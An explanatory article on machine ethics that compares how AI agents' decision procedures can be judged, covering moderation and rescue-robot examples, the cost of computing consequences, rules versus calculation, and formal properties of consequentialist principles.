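# Evaluating the decision procedures of AI agents by ethical criteria

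## What does it mean to judge an AI agent's decision procedure ethically?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave ethically when they act on their own. It combines computer science and moral philosophy, and its publications range from essays on what a machine may ethically do to working software. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) identifies 49 papers, covering 48 machines, that build an ethical machine or describe one in enough detail for someone else to build it. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reports a more recent rise in work with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties.

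Many machines have moral effects although their software contains no moral premises, such as an airliner's autopilot that engineers built to land passengers safely. The philosopher James Moor called such systems implicit ethical agents. He called a system an explicit ethical agent if it draws on moral knowledge or reasoning when it decides, and most of machine ethics concerns agents of this sort. Researchers in the neighbouring field of value alignment more often train systems on human feedback and leave the moral premises unstated. Both fields need a way to judge whether one decision procedure is better than another.

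*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) describes a kitchen robot whose obese owner, in low spirits, orders yet another batch of chocolate muffins. If the robot follows ethical egoism and considers only the owner's satisfaction, it bakes them. If it follows utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the most happiness overall, it refuses because the extra health-care costs fall on everybody.

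A *decision procedure* is the method an agent uses to choose among its options, given its information. The agent's *menu* is the set of options it has in a situation, here baking or refusing. Procedures can be very simple. Rautenbach and Keet describe an early program called Jeremy, which asked its user what actions were available and, for each action, roughly how much pleasure each person would gain and how likely that was. It then calculated which action had the greatest net pleasure and returned it. Its builders admitted that the answer might conflict with obvious moral intuitions. In the muffin case, Jeremy might well return refusing if the user listed everyone who pays for health care, and baking if the user listed only the owner, though it would do the same arithmetic both times.

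### Procedure and criterion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* distinguishes a decision procedure from a *criterion of rightness*, the standard that makes an act right or wrong whether or not the agent consults it. It gives the example of golfers, who do not calculate forces before they swing even though the laws of physics determine where the ball goes. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick all denied that people should work out the general happiness before every act. By their criterion, calculating can even be wrong, when it is likely to go badly and leave people worse off.

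Some critics find it self-defeating for an ethical criterion to recommend a decision procedure that doesn't consult it. Others complain that a criterion nobody consults serves no purpose. The usual reply is that it still helps people choose among procedures and improve them with experience. That reply fits machines better than people, because a designer can consult the criterion at leisure and install whichever procedure best satisfies it, without giving the machine the reason. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) accordingly place the main difficulty of building moral machines more in developing adequate procedures than in identifying the right criterion. The workshop paper *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* argues that the best procedure depends on the agent's capacities, so the best one for a machine may differ from the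 best one for a person.

On some moral theories, following the right decision procedure is enough for acting rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) gives the example of subjective consequentialists, for whom the right act may be to try to bring about the most good, whatever the result. A robot that followed this procedure and hurt someone would have done nothing wrong by that standard, so a tally of injuries would not count directly against the procedure. Evaluating a procedure by its results therefore assumes a different standard of right action.

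Criteria differ in what they look at:

- A *consequentialist criterion* judges options only by their outcomes. For the kitchen robot, these would include the owner's pleasure and health and the bill to everyone else.
- A *deontic criterion* consists of duties, prohibitions or permissions, and may look at means and intentions as well as outcomes. It might give weight to the owner's right to decide what to eat.
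- An *aggregative criterion* combines the values of separate parts, such as gains and losses to different people, into one evaluation.

These labels can overlap. Classical utilitarianism is both consequentialist and aggregative, but a consequentialist may instead rank whole outcomes without adding anything up. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that the right act is the one that best accords with an agent's several duties, which requires weighing them against one another.

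### From relevant factors to a choice

A criterion of rightness and a machine's procedure can both take the form of a *permissibility function*, which receives a set of options and returns the ones that are morally permitted. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, by Limarga, Song and colleagues, defines an ethical principle this way for sets of plans open to an agent in a given starting situation. If the function returns one option, the agent must take it, and if it returns several, the agent may choose any of them. The paper also explicitly allows the function to return nothing, whereas ordinary planning software is designed to recommend at least one plan.

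Baum and Slavkovik put this function in the middle of a process with three stages.

1. *Moral evaluation* picks out the factors that matter morally in the context and scores each option on them.
2. *Moral assessment* sorts the options into permitted and forbidden on the strength of those scores. This is the permissibility function at work.
3. *Moral decision* selects among the permitted options and carries out the choice. Efficiency, the agent's goals and the user's tastes may enter here, provided they do not override the moral constraints.

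Their worked example is a content-moderation agent. Someone has posted the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", from the Vietnam War, with a news article on the dangers of chemical weapons. The picture shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, who is still alive. It is also in the public domain and is a historical document. The agent's menu has two options, removing the post and keeping it. Evaluation discards some facts as irrelevant, such as the hour of posting and the author's name, and marks the options on the rest:

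| | Shows a naked child | Public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | favourable | neutral | unfavourable |
| Keep | unfavourable | favourable | favourable |

One way to summarise the marks is to count the favourable ones, which gives one for removing the post and two for keeping it. If an action needs at least two favourable marks to be permitted, the agent may keep the post but not remove it. If one is enough, the agent may do either.

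Under a priority rule, only the most decisive factor for each option counts. Baum and Slavkovik suppose that history is decisive for removal and nudity for keeping. Both options then get an unfavourable mark, so they tie. The tie depends on using a different decisive factor for each option, and it is hard to see why a moderator would do that. Keeping would win if history were decisive for both options, and removal would win if nudity were. A veto rule forbids any option with an unfavourable mark. Both options have one, so neither is permitted.

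So the same photograph and the same marks can yield keep, remove, either or neither, depending on the procedure. There may still be a right answer about the post. If a criterion of rightness determines that answer, some of these procedures are bad ones for posts like this, but we can't tell which from the marks alone. Baum and Slavkovik then set conditions that any method of combining values should meet, and they argue that letting the public decide only moves the choice of procedure elsewhere.

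The marks are open to dispute as well. Baum and Slavkovik first name the fact that the woman is still alive as morally salient, then leave it out of the factors they score. If it is included and marked the way they mark nudity, removal also has two favourable marks, tying the count. Their formal list of factors relevant to removal contains only nudity, although the table also gives removal an unfavourable mark for history. If the agent followed the list strictly, removal would have no unfavourable mark and the veto rule would permit it. Such slips are easy to make in a small example on paper, but in a deployed moderation system they would determine which posts stay up. Evaluators who examined only the rule for combining marks would miss them.

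When the assessment rules out every option, the agent still has to do something. Baum and Slavkovik mention taking the least objectionable option, asking a human and deferring the decision, and they count handling such dilemmas as part of the agent's moral competence. Deferring is not entirely neutral, since the photograph stays online in the meantime. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue more generally that a decision not to act also has a moral side, in response to researchers who would bar machines from acting alone wherever people disagree about the right act.

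### Three ways to evaluate a procedure

An AI agent's decisions cannot always be checked against agreed right answers, because some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. Dennis and Fisher (2024) start from this fact in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* and argue that collecting stakeholders' values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) find no standard metric or generally accepted method for evaluation. Many researchers make up their own criteria, and a considerable number of publications contain no evaluation at all. Speed is fairly easy to compare across systems, but it does not show whether one system's choices are morally better than another's. Limarga and colleagues report that most earlier work formalised ethical principles using only the researchers' intuitions, without formal comparison.

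Researchers evaluate a decision procedure in three ways. They prove that it meets certain formal conditions, compare its verdicts on cases, or measure what happens when an agent runs it. A small robot that Alan Winfield and colleagues built in 2014 is a useful example because researchers have both run it and proved things about it. The robot predicts the consequences of its possible actions and tries to keep stand-ins for humans from falling into a virtual hole.

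**Proof.** Louise Dennis and colleagues later modelled the robot's reasoning and verified it by model checking, which tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a modelled system. One property was roughly that the robot selects an action it predicts will leave the human in the hole only if it predicts the same outcome for every other action open to it. A proof covers every situation the model can represent, including ones nobody thought to try. But the proven property may have no moral importance, or it may hold in the model while the robot's motors and sensors misbehave.

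In **comparison on cases**, evaluators give the procedure a situation and compare its verdict with a reference answer, which may come from an ethical theory, experts or the public. The method works even when nobody can interpret the system's inner workings, and it ties evaluation to judgments people hold. Its reliability depends on the quality of the cases and the reference answers. The widely used ETHICS dataset includes only scenarios in which the right choice is clear, so two procedures that disagree only on hard cases could earn the same score on it. When the reference answers come from surveys, a high score shows agreement with the people surveyed, who may be biased or disagree with one another.

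One way to judge an agent's decision procedure is to measure how the agent behaves in operation. Winfield's team ran three sets of trials with a robot. In the first, the robot only had to steer itself around a hole. In the second, it also had to keep a stand-in for a human from falling in, and in the third, the team added another stand-in to create a dilemma. Trials like these can expose failures of timing, sensing and prediction that a proof about the agent's reasoning would leave out. But they cover only the situations that someone stages, and the evaluator needs a criterion of rightness to decide which results are good.

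The trials with two humans also show a limit of the property that Dennis and colleagues proved. Suppose the robot can reach only one person in time, and the property is stated separately for each person. Whichever person the robot saves, it selects an action that lets the other fall when a different action would have prevented that fall, so no choice satisfies the property for both. Counting rescues does not help either, because the robot saves one person in both cases.

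## Should a machine calculate consequences or follow rules?

Winfield's robot chooses by predicting consequences. Many consequentialists think people should not usually decide this way. Whether machines should do so depends largely on whether the reasons that apply to people also apply to machines.

### Why a consequentialist may refuse to calculate

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative would do more good. Critics objected that nobody could apply this and that attempts to do so led to paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections confuse a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure, and that the difficulty of applying a criterion does not count against its truth. But the distinction does not settle which procedure to use instead. R. M. Hare and Peter Railton gave well-known answers, which Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*,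 groups as indirect utilitarianism.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare distinguished two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as keeping promises, without working out the effects. At the critical level, they work out the effects to choose their principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would need only critical thinking. He contrasted it with a "prole" who cannot think critically and has to get principles from somebody else. Real people fall between these extremes, and presumably so do machines. A machine might be close to the archangel at scheduling ambulances but close to the prole at noticing that a patient is frightened.

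In Railton's (1984) example, Juan and Linda are married but live in different cities. One week Linda seems low, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her, although the fare would have done more good as a donation towards a village well. If Juan weighed every such trip against the well, he might be a worse husband and do less good over his lifetime, even if his arithmetic were always right. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" therefore tries to lead a life with good consequences without always aiming at them, and would change that life if it stopped being morally defensible. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) had already asked which motives are most useful without assuming that the best one is a desire to maximise utility.

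An act utilitarian can install a rule in a machine and still hold that the machine acts wrongly whenever breaking the rule would have done more good. The designer accepts those wrong acts to avoid a larger number of other wrong acts. This does not require rule utilitarianism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains as looking at the effects of types of action instead of individual actions.

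### The argument from capacities

*Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* argues that some machines should use decision procedures that people should not, because the right procedure depends on an agent's capacities. The paper connects this conclusion to the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people who aim at their own pleasure tend to get less of it.

The premise that the procedure an agent should use depends on its capacities is plausible if a procedure is a tool for meeting some independent criterion. It is less secure if following the procedure is part of what makes an act right, as some Kantians might hold. On that view, an agent's limits might excuse it from a procedure it cannot carry out, but extra speed or knowledge would give it no reason to switch to another.

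Which differences between machines and people matter depends on why people should not calculate consequences. If the reason is that calculation spoils friendships and pleasures, it does not apply to a machine that has neither. If the reason is that people favour themselves, it may not apply to a machine either, unless its training data or manufacturer has introduced some other bias. If the reason is that other people need to know in advance what an agent will do, it applies to machines too.

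The argument also leaves open whether a machine should calculate more or less than a person. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) points out that an artificial agent has no common-sense understanding unless someone programs it in. A person who has promised to come to lunch knows that helping an injured stranger is a good enough reason to be late. A robot's short list of hand-written rules may not include this exception, so the robot would need more rules than a person does, or a narrower job. Language models have since learned much common sense from text, so the point now applies less widely.

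Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, thinks the differences between machines and people favour calculating consequences. On this view, machines are more reliable than people at moral arithmetic, and more impartial. A machine that maximises a single value also avoids conflicts between duties, which could leave a rule-following machine with no answer. When no one is supervising the machine, stopping to call for help may be as harmful as a wrong choice.

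### What faster computers would fix

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how much computation this calculation would take. It generously assumes that the machine can consult an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan's outcome. Choosing the best of *n* actions then takes about *n* steps. The problem gets harder when the machine can combine actions, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, two medicines may each help a patient but be dangerous together. With *n* actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and many more plans if order matters.

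| Possible actions | Combinations, ignoring order | Plans, counting order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7.2 × 10³² |

A machine that checks a billion combinations a second needs about one second to check every combination of 30 actions, 13 days for 50 and 37 years for 60. (Stenseke's text mistakenly gives 37 billion years for 60.) If order matters, 20 actions take about 210 years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle about ten more actions if order doesn't matter, but only 22 instead of 20 if it does. More computing power therefore solves the problem only when there are few actions to consider.

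These figures apply when the machine has no information about how the actions interact and has to check every plan. If the actions' values add up, it can just include every action with a positive value. Stenseke also requires the machine to find the best plan, and considers the objection that morality may only require a permissible one. Stenseke replies that someone must then justify how far below the best a plan may fall. That is fair, but it applies to rules as well, since people often adopt a rule without measuring how much good they give up by following it.

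Without the oracle, the machine has to predict effects itself. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which. In Stenseke's example, a public holiday affects how many operators are on duty at a train station, which affects how stressed they are, and their stress affects the chance of a runaway trolley. If the variables form a simple chain, prediction is fast, taking roughly 4,000 steps for a thousand yes-or-no variables. For networks of arbitrary shape, exact prediction is NP-hard, which means that most computer scientists believe no method can stay fast on every case as the network grows. Approximating the answer within a guaranteed margin of error is also NP-hard. Designers can make prediction fast again by limiting the arrows, but the network may then leave out causes that matter.

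More computing power allows larger networks, but a machine needs observation to learn which arrows belong in them, and it cannot safely learn by trial and error which of its actions are catastrophic. If an agent sees only part of its surroundings and has to plan for an unlimited future, no algorithm finds the best policy in every case, however fast the computer. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. A consequentialist who accepts Bales's distinction can agree and still keep consequentialism as the criterion of right action.

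Della Foresta answers the worry about missing information by requiring only that a machine do at least as well as a person. The machine can use shortcuts, such as prioritizing its immediate surroundings and heavily discounting distant effects. This standard is sensible, but a policy of prioritizing what is nearby is itself a rule, and the machine would be following it because it could not calculate all the consequences.

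Other agents also make consequences harder to predict. To predict what agent B will do, agent A may need to work out what B expects A to do, and so on. If A considers four possible models of B at each of four levels of this reasoning, it has 256 planning problems to solve, each of them hard. Faster computers allow more levels, although Stenseke cites simulations in which going beyond two levels brought no notable advantage. Speed doesn't help when B can watch A move first, because A's move may change what B does and make A's prediction wrong.

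Extra computing power can even lead to worse outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they know how many rounds they will play, perfectly rational players reason backwards from the last round and betray each other in every round. Stenseke reports a 1985 result by Abraham Neyman that players with too little memory to count the rounds can settle into cooperation.

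Rules avoid much of this work at the moment of choice. A rule of the form "if X, do Y" takes a single step, provided that the machine can recognise X and somebody has established that Y is right whenever X holds. Both conditions can be hard to meet. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could do harm in countless ways. A version of the golden rule might check each action against everyone's preferences. With two actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, that makes 80 billion checks, which a modern computer can do quickly, but finding out what eight billion people prefer is hard. Stenseke describes reliance on rules as "optimistic conservatism", because it rests on the assumption that what worked before will keep working. That assumption is safest where the same situation recurs often and someone checks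 the results.

### Whether others can rely on the machine

Rules also help the people around the machine. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* favours consequentialism but acknowledges that a rule-following machine is more predictable and so seems safer. Consequentialists can value this predictability because it has good effects when people can rely on the machine. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules.

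Della Foresta argues that consequentialism is also predictable because it gives consistent verdicts. But a machine can always give the same answer to the same inputs and still surprise people who cannot see those inputs. A pedestrian can predict that a car will stop at a red light if it always follows that rule. If the car stops only when stopping is best overall, the pedestrian would also need to know who is inside it and what is coming up behind.

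Della Foresta's main example is about coordination. Two self-driving cars that can communicate are travelling side by side on a crowded motorway, car A with five occupants and car B with one. A third car swerves towards A. If A brakes, accelerates or does nothing, at least five people are likely to be badly hurt. If B drives off the road, A can move into B's lane, and perhaps only B's occupant is hurt. Della Foresta argues that B must leave the road, and that the plan fails if B's manufacturer has programmed it to always protect its occupant.

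The example shows the value of a shared procedure, but a rule that the car with fewer occupants gives way would produce the same result as calculation. Cars that calculate might also disagree with each other. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) discusses numerous "free variables" in consequentialism, whose right settings are subject to conflicting intuitions. If B gave a near-certain death much more weight than several likely injuries, it might stay on the road. A would then have to choose between doing nothing and changing speed. Della Foresta's table gives these options the same score, despite the claim that consequentialism always gives an unambiguous answer. Better estimates of the probabilities might break the tie, if the car had time to make them.

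Traffic lights illustrate a kind of coordination that is easier to compute. Each driver gets a signal and has no reason to ignore it so long as the others obey theirs. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Stenseke notes that computers can find a correlated equilibrium fairly easily for many kinds of game, but that finding the best one is generally NP-hard. A society of machines may therefore do better to adopt a workable convention than to keep searching for the ideal one.

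A defender of calculation can reply that a machine that calculates well would count the value of being reliable, and so would keep most of its promises. But other people would have to trust its estimate of that value each time, and they usually cannot check it. They could check much more easily whether it had kept a simple rule.

### A break-even example

Suppose a hospital robot holds patients' painkillers and is never allowed to give an extra dose without a nurse's approval. Out of 1,000 requests, waiting for the nurse is right in 950. In the other 50, the patient suffers needlessly while waiting. Each needless wait counts as a loss of 2, and each wrongly given dose as a loss of 10. A robot that follows the rule always waits, so its total loss is 50 × 2 = 100.

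Suppose a second robot judges each request on its merits and gets it wrong with probability *e*, whatever the kind of request. Its expected loss is *e* × (950 × 10 + 50 × 2), or 9,600*e*. The two robots do equally well when 9,600*e* = 100, or when *e* is about 1.04%. At an error rate of 2%, the second robot is right in 98% of cases and the rule in only 95%, but the second robot loses 192, almost twice as much, because each of the rule's mistakes loses 2 rather than 10.

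In general, let *p* be the share of cases in which the rule gives the wrong answer, *L* the loss each time it does, and *H* the loss from wrongly breaking it. The break-even error rate is then

*e*\* = *pL* / (*pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*).

Calculation looks better where exceptions are common or costly to miss, and worse where wrongly breaking the rule does great damage.

The same calculation can include how far nurses can rely on the robot. If they have to watch the calculating robot more closely, and this adds 0.05 to its loss per request, its total loss rises by 50 and the break-even rate falls to about 0.52%. If it adds 0.1 per request, even a robot that never made a mistake would only match the rule, so more computing power could not make it better than the rule.

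The robot does much better with a mixture like Hare's, in which it follows the rule by default and calculates only in 100 flagged cases, which include all 50 exceptions. If we ignore the effort of watching the robot, its expected loss is *e* × (50 × 10 + 50 × 2), or 600*e*, which is lower than the plain rule's loss at any error rate below about 16.7%. If the flags catch only 40 of the exceptions, the limit is still about 11.8%. Much therefore depends on how well the flags pick out the exceptions. Hare's scheme has the same difficulty, because a person has to know when to stop and think.

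The hospital would also have to find out the robot's error rate. To be 95% confident that a robot judging every request errs less than 1.04% of the time, the hospital would need to see it handle 287 test requests in a row without a mistake. The tests would need the same mix of requests as the ward, and somebody would have to decide the right answer to each beforehand.

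## How can consequentialist principles be compared formally?

In the hospital example, each mistake had a numerical penalty, and the better robot was the one with the lower total. Consequentialists use such numbers in different ways. Some require an agent to choose the best plan available, while others only require it to improve on the present state of affairs or to do no avoidable harm. Limarga and colleagues wrote five such principles as permissibility functions in one logical language and worked out which of 15 properties each principle has. Seven of the properties are choice conditions from social choice theory, and the other eight concern welfare, harm and responsibility.

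The language is the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about change introduced by the computer scientist John McCarthy. A *situation* is a history made up of a starting point and every action since. For each action, the modeller writes down when an agent can perform it and which facts it changes. A fact holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. A computer can use these rules to work out which facts hold at the end of any plan.

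Those facts make up the plan's *end state*. All five principles treat plans with the same end state alike, even if their histories differ. Means can still affect the evaluation to some extent, because a modeller can include "the robot has lied" among the facts.

### The five principles

Let g(π) be the goodness of the end state of plan π, and g₀ the goodness of the starting state. Let H(π) be the set of harms in the end state of π, and H₀ the set of harms in the starting state. Let U be the set of unavoidable harms, which are those present in the end state of every available plan.

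| Principle | Permits plan π if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | g(π) ≥ g(π′) for every plan π′ on the menu | No available plan ends better |
| "Hedonism" | g(π) > g₀ | The plan ends better than things began |
| No new harm | H(π) − H₀ ⊆ U | Any harm that was not there at the start is unavoidable |
| Remove harm | H(π) ∩ H₀ ⊆ U | Any harm left over from the start is unavoidable |
| Harm avoidance | H(π) ⊆ U | Any harm at the end is unavoidable |

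The label "hedonism" is unusual here because philosophers normally use it for the view that only pleasure is good in itself, whereas the goodness function can measure anything. The three harm principles need only a list of harms, not a goodness function. Limarga and colleagues count this as an advantage because it is often hard to assign a number to a whole state of the world. "Harm avoidance" permits a plan exactly when "no new harm" and "remove harm" both permit it, since any harm present at the end was either present at the start or new.

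Other researchers give similar names to different functions. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), utilitarianism compares a plan's end state with every state the robot could reach. Limarga and colleagues compare it only with the end states of the candidate plans, all of which achieve some acceptable goal. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel but could do more good by abandoning the delivery to help someone. The first version forbids every delivery, while the second permits the best one.

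### The burning building

A fire has just started on the top floor of a building with all the employees inside. A robot can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department. Unless it evacuates people immediately, they get hurt, and the longer the fire burns, the more it damages the building. If the robot uses each action at most once, it has 15 plans, five starting with each action.

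Limarga and colleagues first define goodness as the number of employees who are unhurt at the end. Utilitarianism then permits the five plans that start with evacuation, including one in which the robot does nothing else and lets the building burn. "Hedonism" permits no plans because it requires the number of unhurt people to increase, and nobody is hurt at the start. If its definition used ≥ instead of >, it would permit the same five plans as utilitarianism.

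That small change would not fix the larger problem, the choice of baseline. We normally judge a rescue against what would have happened without it, which here is many injuries. The definition instead uses the moment before the rescue began as its baseline, so the robot gets no credit for preventing harm that has not yet occurred.

Next, the goodness function combines a penalty for injuries with a reward for putting out the fire. Utilitarianism now permits four plans: evacuating and extinguishing in either order, with or without a call afterwards. "Hedonism" still permits no plan, even though a robot that evacuates everyone and then puts out the fire leaves nobody hurt and nothing burning. This result holds only if the damage during the evacuation counts for at least as much as the reward for extinguishing the fire.

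With these weights, utilitarianism also permits the robot to save the building while people get hurt. Limarga and colleagues ask when that could be acceptable and suggest ranking the values instead. If the robot first selects the plans that are best for safety and then chooses among those by the state of the building, only two plans remain. In both, the robot evacuates people and then extinguishes the fire, and in one it also makes a call afterwards. "Hedonism" again permits no plan.

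For the harm principles, they vary which harms count:

| | Only injuries count | Only fire damage counts | Both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new harm | Evacuate first | Any plan | Evacuate first |
| Remove harm | Any plan | Extinguish first | Extinguish first |
| Harm avoidance | Evacuate first | Extinguish first | No plan |

Harm avoidance permits no plan in the last column because it judges each harm separately. Some plans avoid injuries and others avoid fire damage, so each harm counts as avoidable and the robot has to avoid both. It can't avoid both, because it can only do one thing first. Winfield's robot faced a similar problem when it had two people to save and time to reach only one. Limarga and colleagues classify every sentence as either harmful or not, and leave degrees of harm to later work. If injuries counted as worse than damage, the robot could at least choose a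 plan that starts with evacuation.

The difference between the first two rows depends on how the modeller describes the damage. *No new harm* permits every plan when only fire damage counts, so the model must treat that damage as present from the start. A modeller could just as well say that the damage begins when the robot delays. If both harms counted, *no new harm* would then permit no plan and *remove harm* would permit every plan. *Harm avoidance* would give the same answer either way, because it ignores when a harm began.

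The "no new harm" principle also fits its motivation poorly. Limarga and colleagues present it as the idea that an agent should not be actively responsible for harm. Yet if the robot calls the fire department first, the injuries count against it under this principle, even though the fire causes them. The do-no-harm principle in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* forbids a plan only if the plan causes something bad. Under that principle, whether the robot may call first would depend on whether its delay counts as a cause of the injuries.

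The model disadvantages calling in another way. In the original story, the robot sets off the fire alarm while it calls, and an alarm normally makes people leave by themselves. The formal version includes the call but leaves out this effect. If the effect were included, calling first might well be the best plan.

### Eight ethical properties

One example can show that two principles differ, but not how they behave in general. The eight ethical properties are requirements that a permissibility function must meet on every menu.

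| Property | Requirement | Utilitarianism | "Hedonism" | No new harm | Remove harm | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | If it permits a plan, it permits every available plan with the same end state | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Maximal welfare | No available plan is better than one it permits | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Aggregationism | If it permits a plan, it permits every available plan that is at least as good | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
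| Independence | If it permits a plan on one menu, it permits that plan on every menu that includes it | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Beneficence | Every plan it permits ends better than things began | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Positive responsibility | If it permits a plan, it permits every available plan that makes the same facts newly true | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Negative responsibility | If it permits a plan, it permits every available plan that keeps the same facts true from the start | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
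| Harmlessness | If it permits a plan, it permits every available plan whose harms are all among that plan's harms | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Properties like these can explain results that seemed specific to the example. Any function that satisfies beneficence permits no plan when none improves on the initial state. Often no plan does so in an emergency, so a designer of rescue robots has a reason to reject beneficence, and therefore "hedonism", which satisfies it, before looking at particular fires.

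Limarga and colleagues were surprised that harm avoidance meets neither responsibility property, although it combines the two principles that meet one each. A small example shows why. A robot enters a kitchen where gas is leaking. The model contains two facts, both harmful: that gas is leaking and that someone has a burn. The robot can

- stop the leak,
- do nothing, or
- stop the leak but burn someone in the process.

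Harm avoidance permits only stopping the leak safely. Doing nothing makes no facts newly true, just like stopping the leak safely, so under positive responsibility the function would have to permit it too. Burning someone while stopping the leak preserves no facts from the start, which is also the case when the leak is stopped safely, so under negative responsibility the function would have to permit that as well.

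Each responsibility property requires the verdict to depend on only one part of the end state, either what is new or what is left over. Under harm avoidance, the verdict depends on both parts, so harm avoidance fails both properties because it makes the robot responsible for more. This failure is less serious than the properties' names suggest. Two plans that agree on both parts have the same end state, so consequential equivalence already requires the same verdict on them, and harm avoidance meets that requirement.

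The "no new harm" principle satisfies positive responsibility only if each harm is a single basic fact. The definitions refer to harmful sentences, which could combine facts. Suppose a sink contains bleach, and the harm is having both bleach and acid in it. One plan rinses out the bleach and then pours in acid, while another just pours in acid. Both plans make the same new fact true, that there is acid in the sink, but the principle permits only the first.

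### What the properties measure

Aggregationism is meant to express the utilitarian idea that the general welfare is the sum of individual welfare. Its formal version doesn't refer to individuals and requires only that any plan at least as good as a permitted plan also be permitted, whichever measure of goodness is used.

Suppose the goodness function for the burning building counts only whether the owner is unhurt. One plan saves the owner and leaves twenty employees injured, and another saves the employees and leaves the owner injured. The utilitarian function permits only the first plan. It still satisfies aggregationism, maximal welfare and consequential equivalence, the three properties that Limarga and colleagues consider distinctive of utilitarianism, because none of them restricts what the goodness function counts.

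They name impartiality as another part of utilitarianism but do not test it separately, because they take it to follow from consequential equivalence. It does not follow, because an end state includes who is hurt. A state in which the owner is hurt therefore differs from one in which a cleaner is hurt, and consequential equivalence does not constrain how different states compare. An impartial goodness function would have to give the same number when two people swap places. One that adds welfare across people would also need a separate welfare figure for each of them.

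Counting the properties each principle meets would be a bad way to choose among them. A function that forbids every plan on every menu meets all eight, because each property restricts only functions that permit something. A function that permits everything meets six, failing only maximal welfare and beneficence. "Hedonism" meets four, and none of the other principles meets more than three. Limarga and colleagues instead suggest using the properties to check whether a formal definition captures the principle its author intended, and to choose a principle that suits the context.

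The checking works quite well for catching mistakes, as tests do in a program. It is weaker as evidence about the principles, because several properties came from the same principles they are used to distinguish. Maximal welfare nearly repeats the definition of utilitarianism, and beneficence does the same for "hedonism". Entries that nobody built in, such as the two crosses for harm avoidance, are more informative.

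Limarga and colleagues also say that they have no representation result, a theorem that only one principle has a given set of properties. The eight properties are not enough for such a result for "hedonism", because a stricter principle that permits a plan only if it improves on the starting state by at least ten units satisfies and fails exactly the same properties.

A short argument proves such a theorem for utilitarianism. A function that satisfies maximal welfare permits only the best plans. If it permits one of them, aggregationism requires it to permit every other plan that is equally good. So a function with both properties that always permits something must be the utilitarian one, provided that every menu has a best plan. The requirement to permit something is one of the paper's seven choice conditions. But both properties refer to the goodness function, so the theorem adds little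 to the definition, and it doesn't settle whose welfare counts.

### Comparing principles by example

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) compared consequentialist principles on a medical case in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*. Felix Lindner and colleagues later compared principles by the computing time and memory they require.

In the medical case, a doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments for a serious disease. One treatment, Gamma, kills thirty patients, and thirty of the patients it cures survive only because they receive organs from those it kills. Berreby and colleagues wrote a program that separates its account of what is good from its principles of right action, so that they could change one and keep the other. In one version, helpfulness is good, so a cure counts for a treatment, a death counts against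 it, and an unchanged patient does not count either way. In the other, the good is respect for the right to life, so every patient whom the treatment does not kill counts in its favour.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Score for helpfulness | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Score for the right to life | 60 | 50 | 40 |

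They then ran five consequentialist principles on both versions:

| Principle | Treatments permitted, by helpfulness | Treatments permitted, by the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid actions with only bad effects | All | All |
| Choose the least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Forbid actions that do more harm than good | Beta, Gamma | All |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | All | All |

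Act utilitarianism switches from permitting only Gamma to permitting only Alpha when the account of the good changes, even though the medical facts stay the same. In this case, the account of the good matters as much as the choice of principle, but the eight properties do not restrict it. The source of Gamma's organs makes no difference under any of the five principles.

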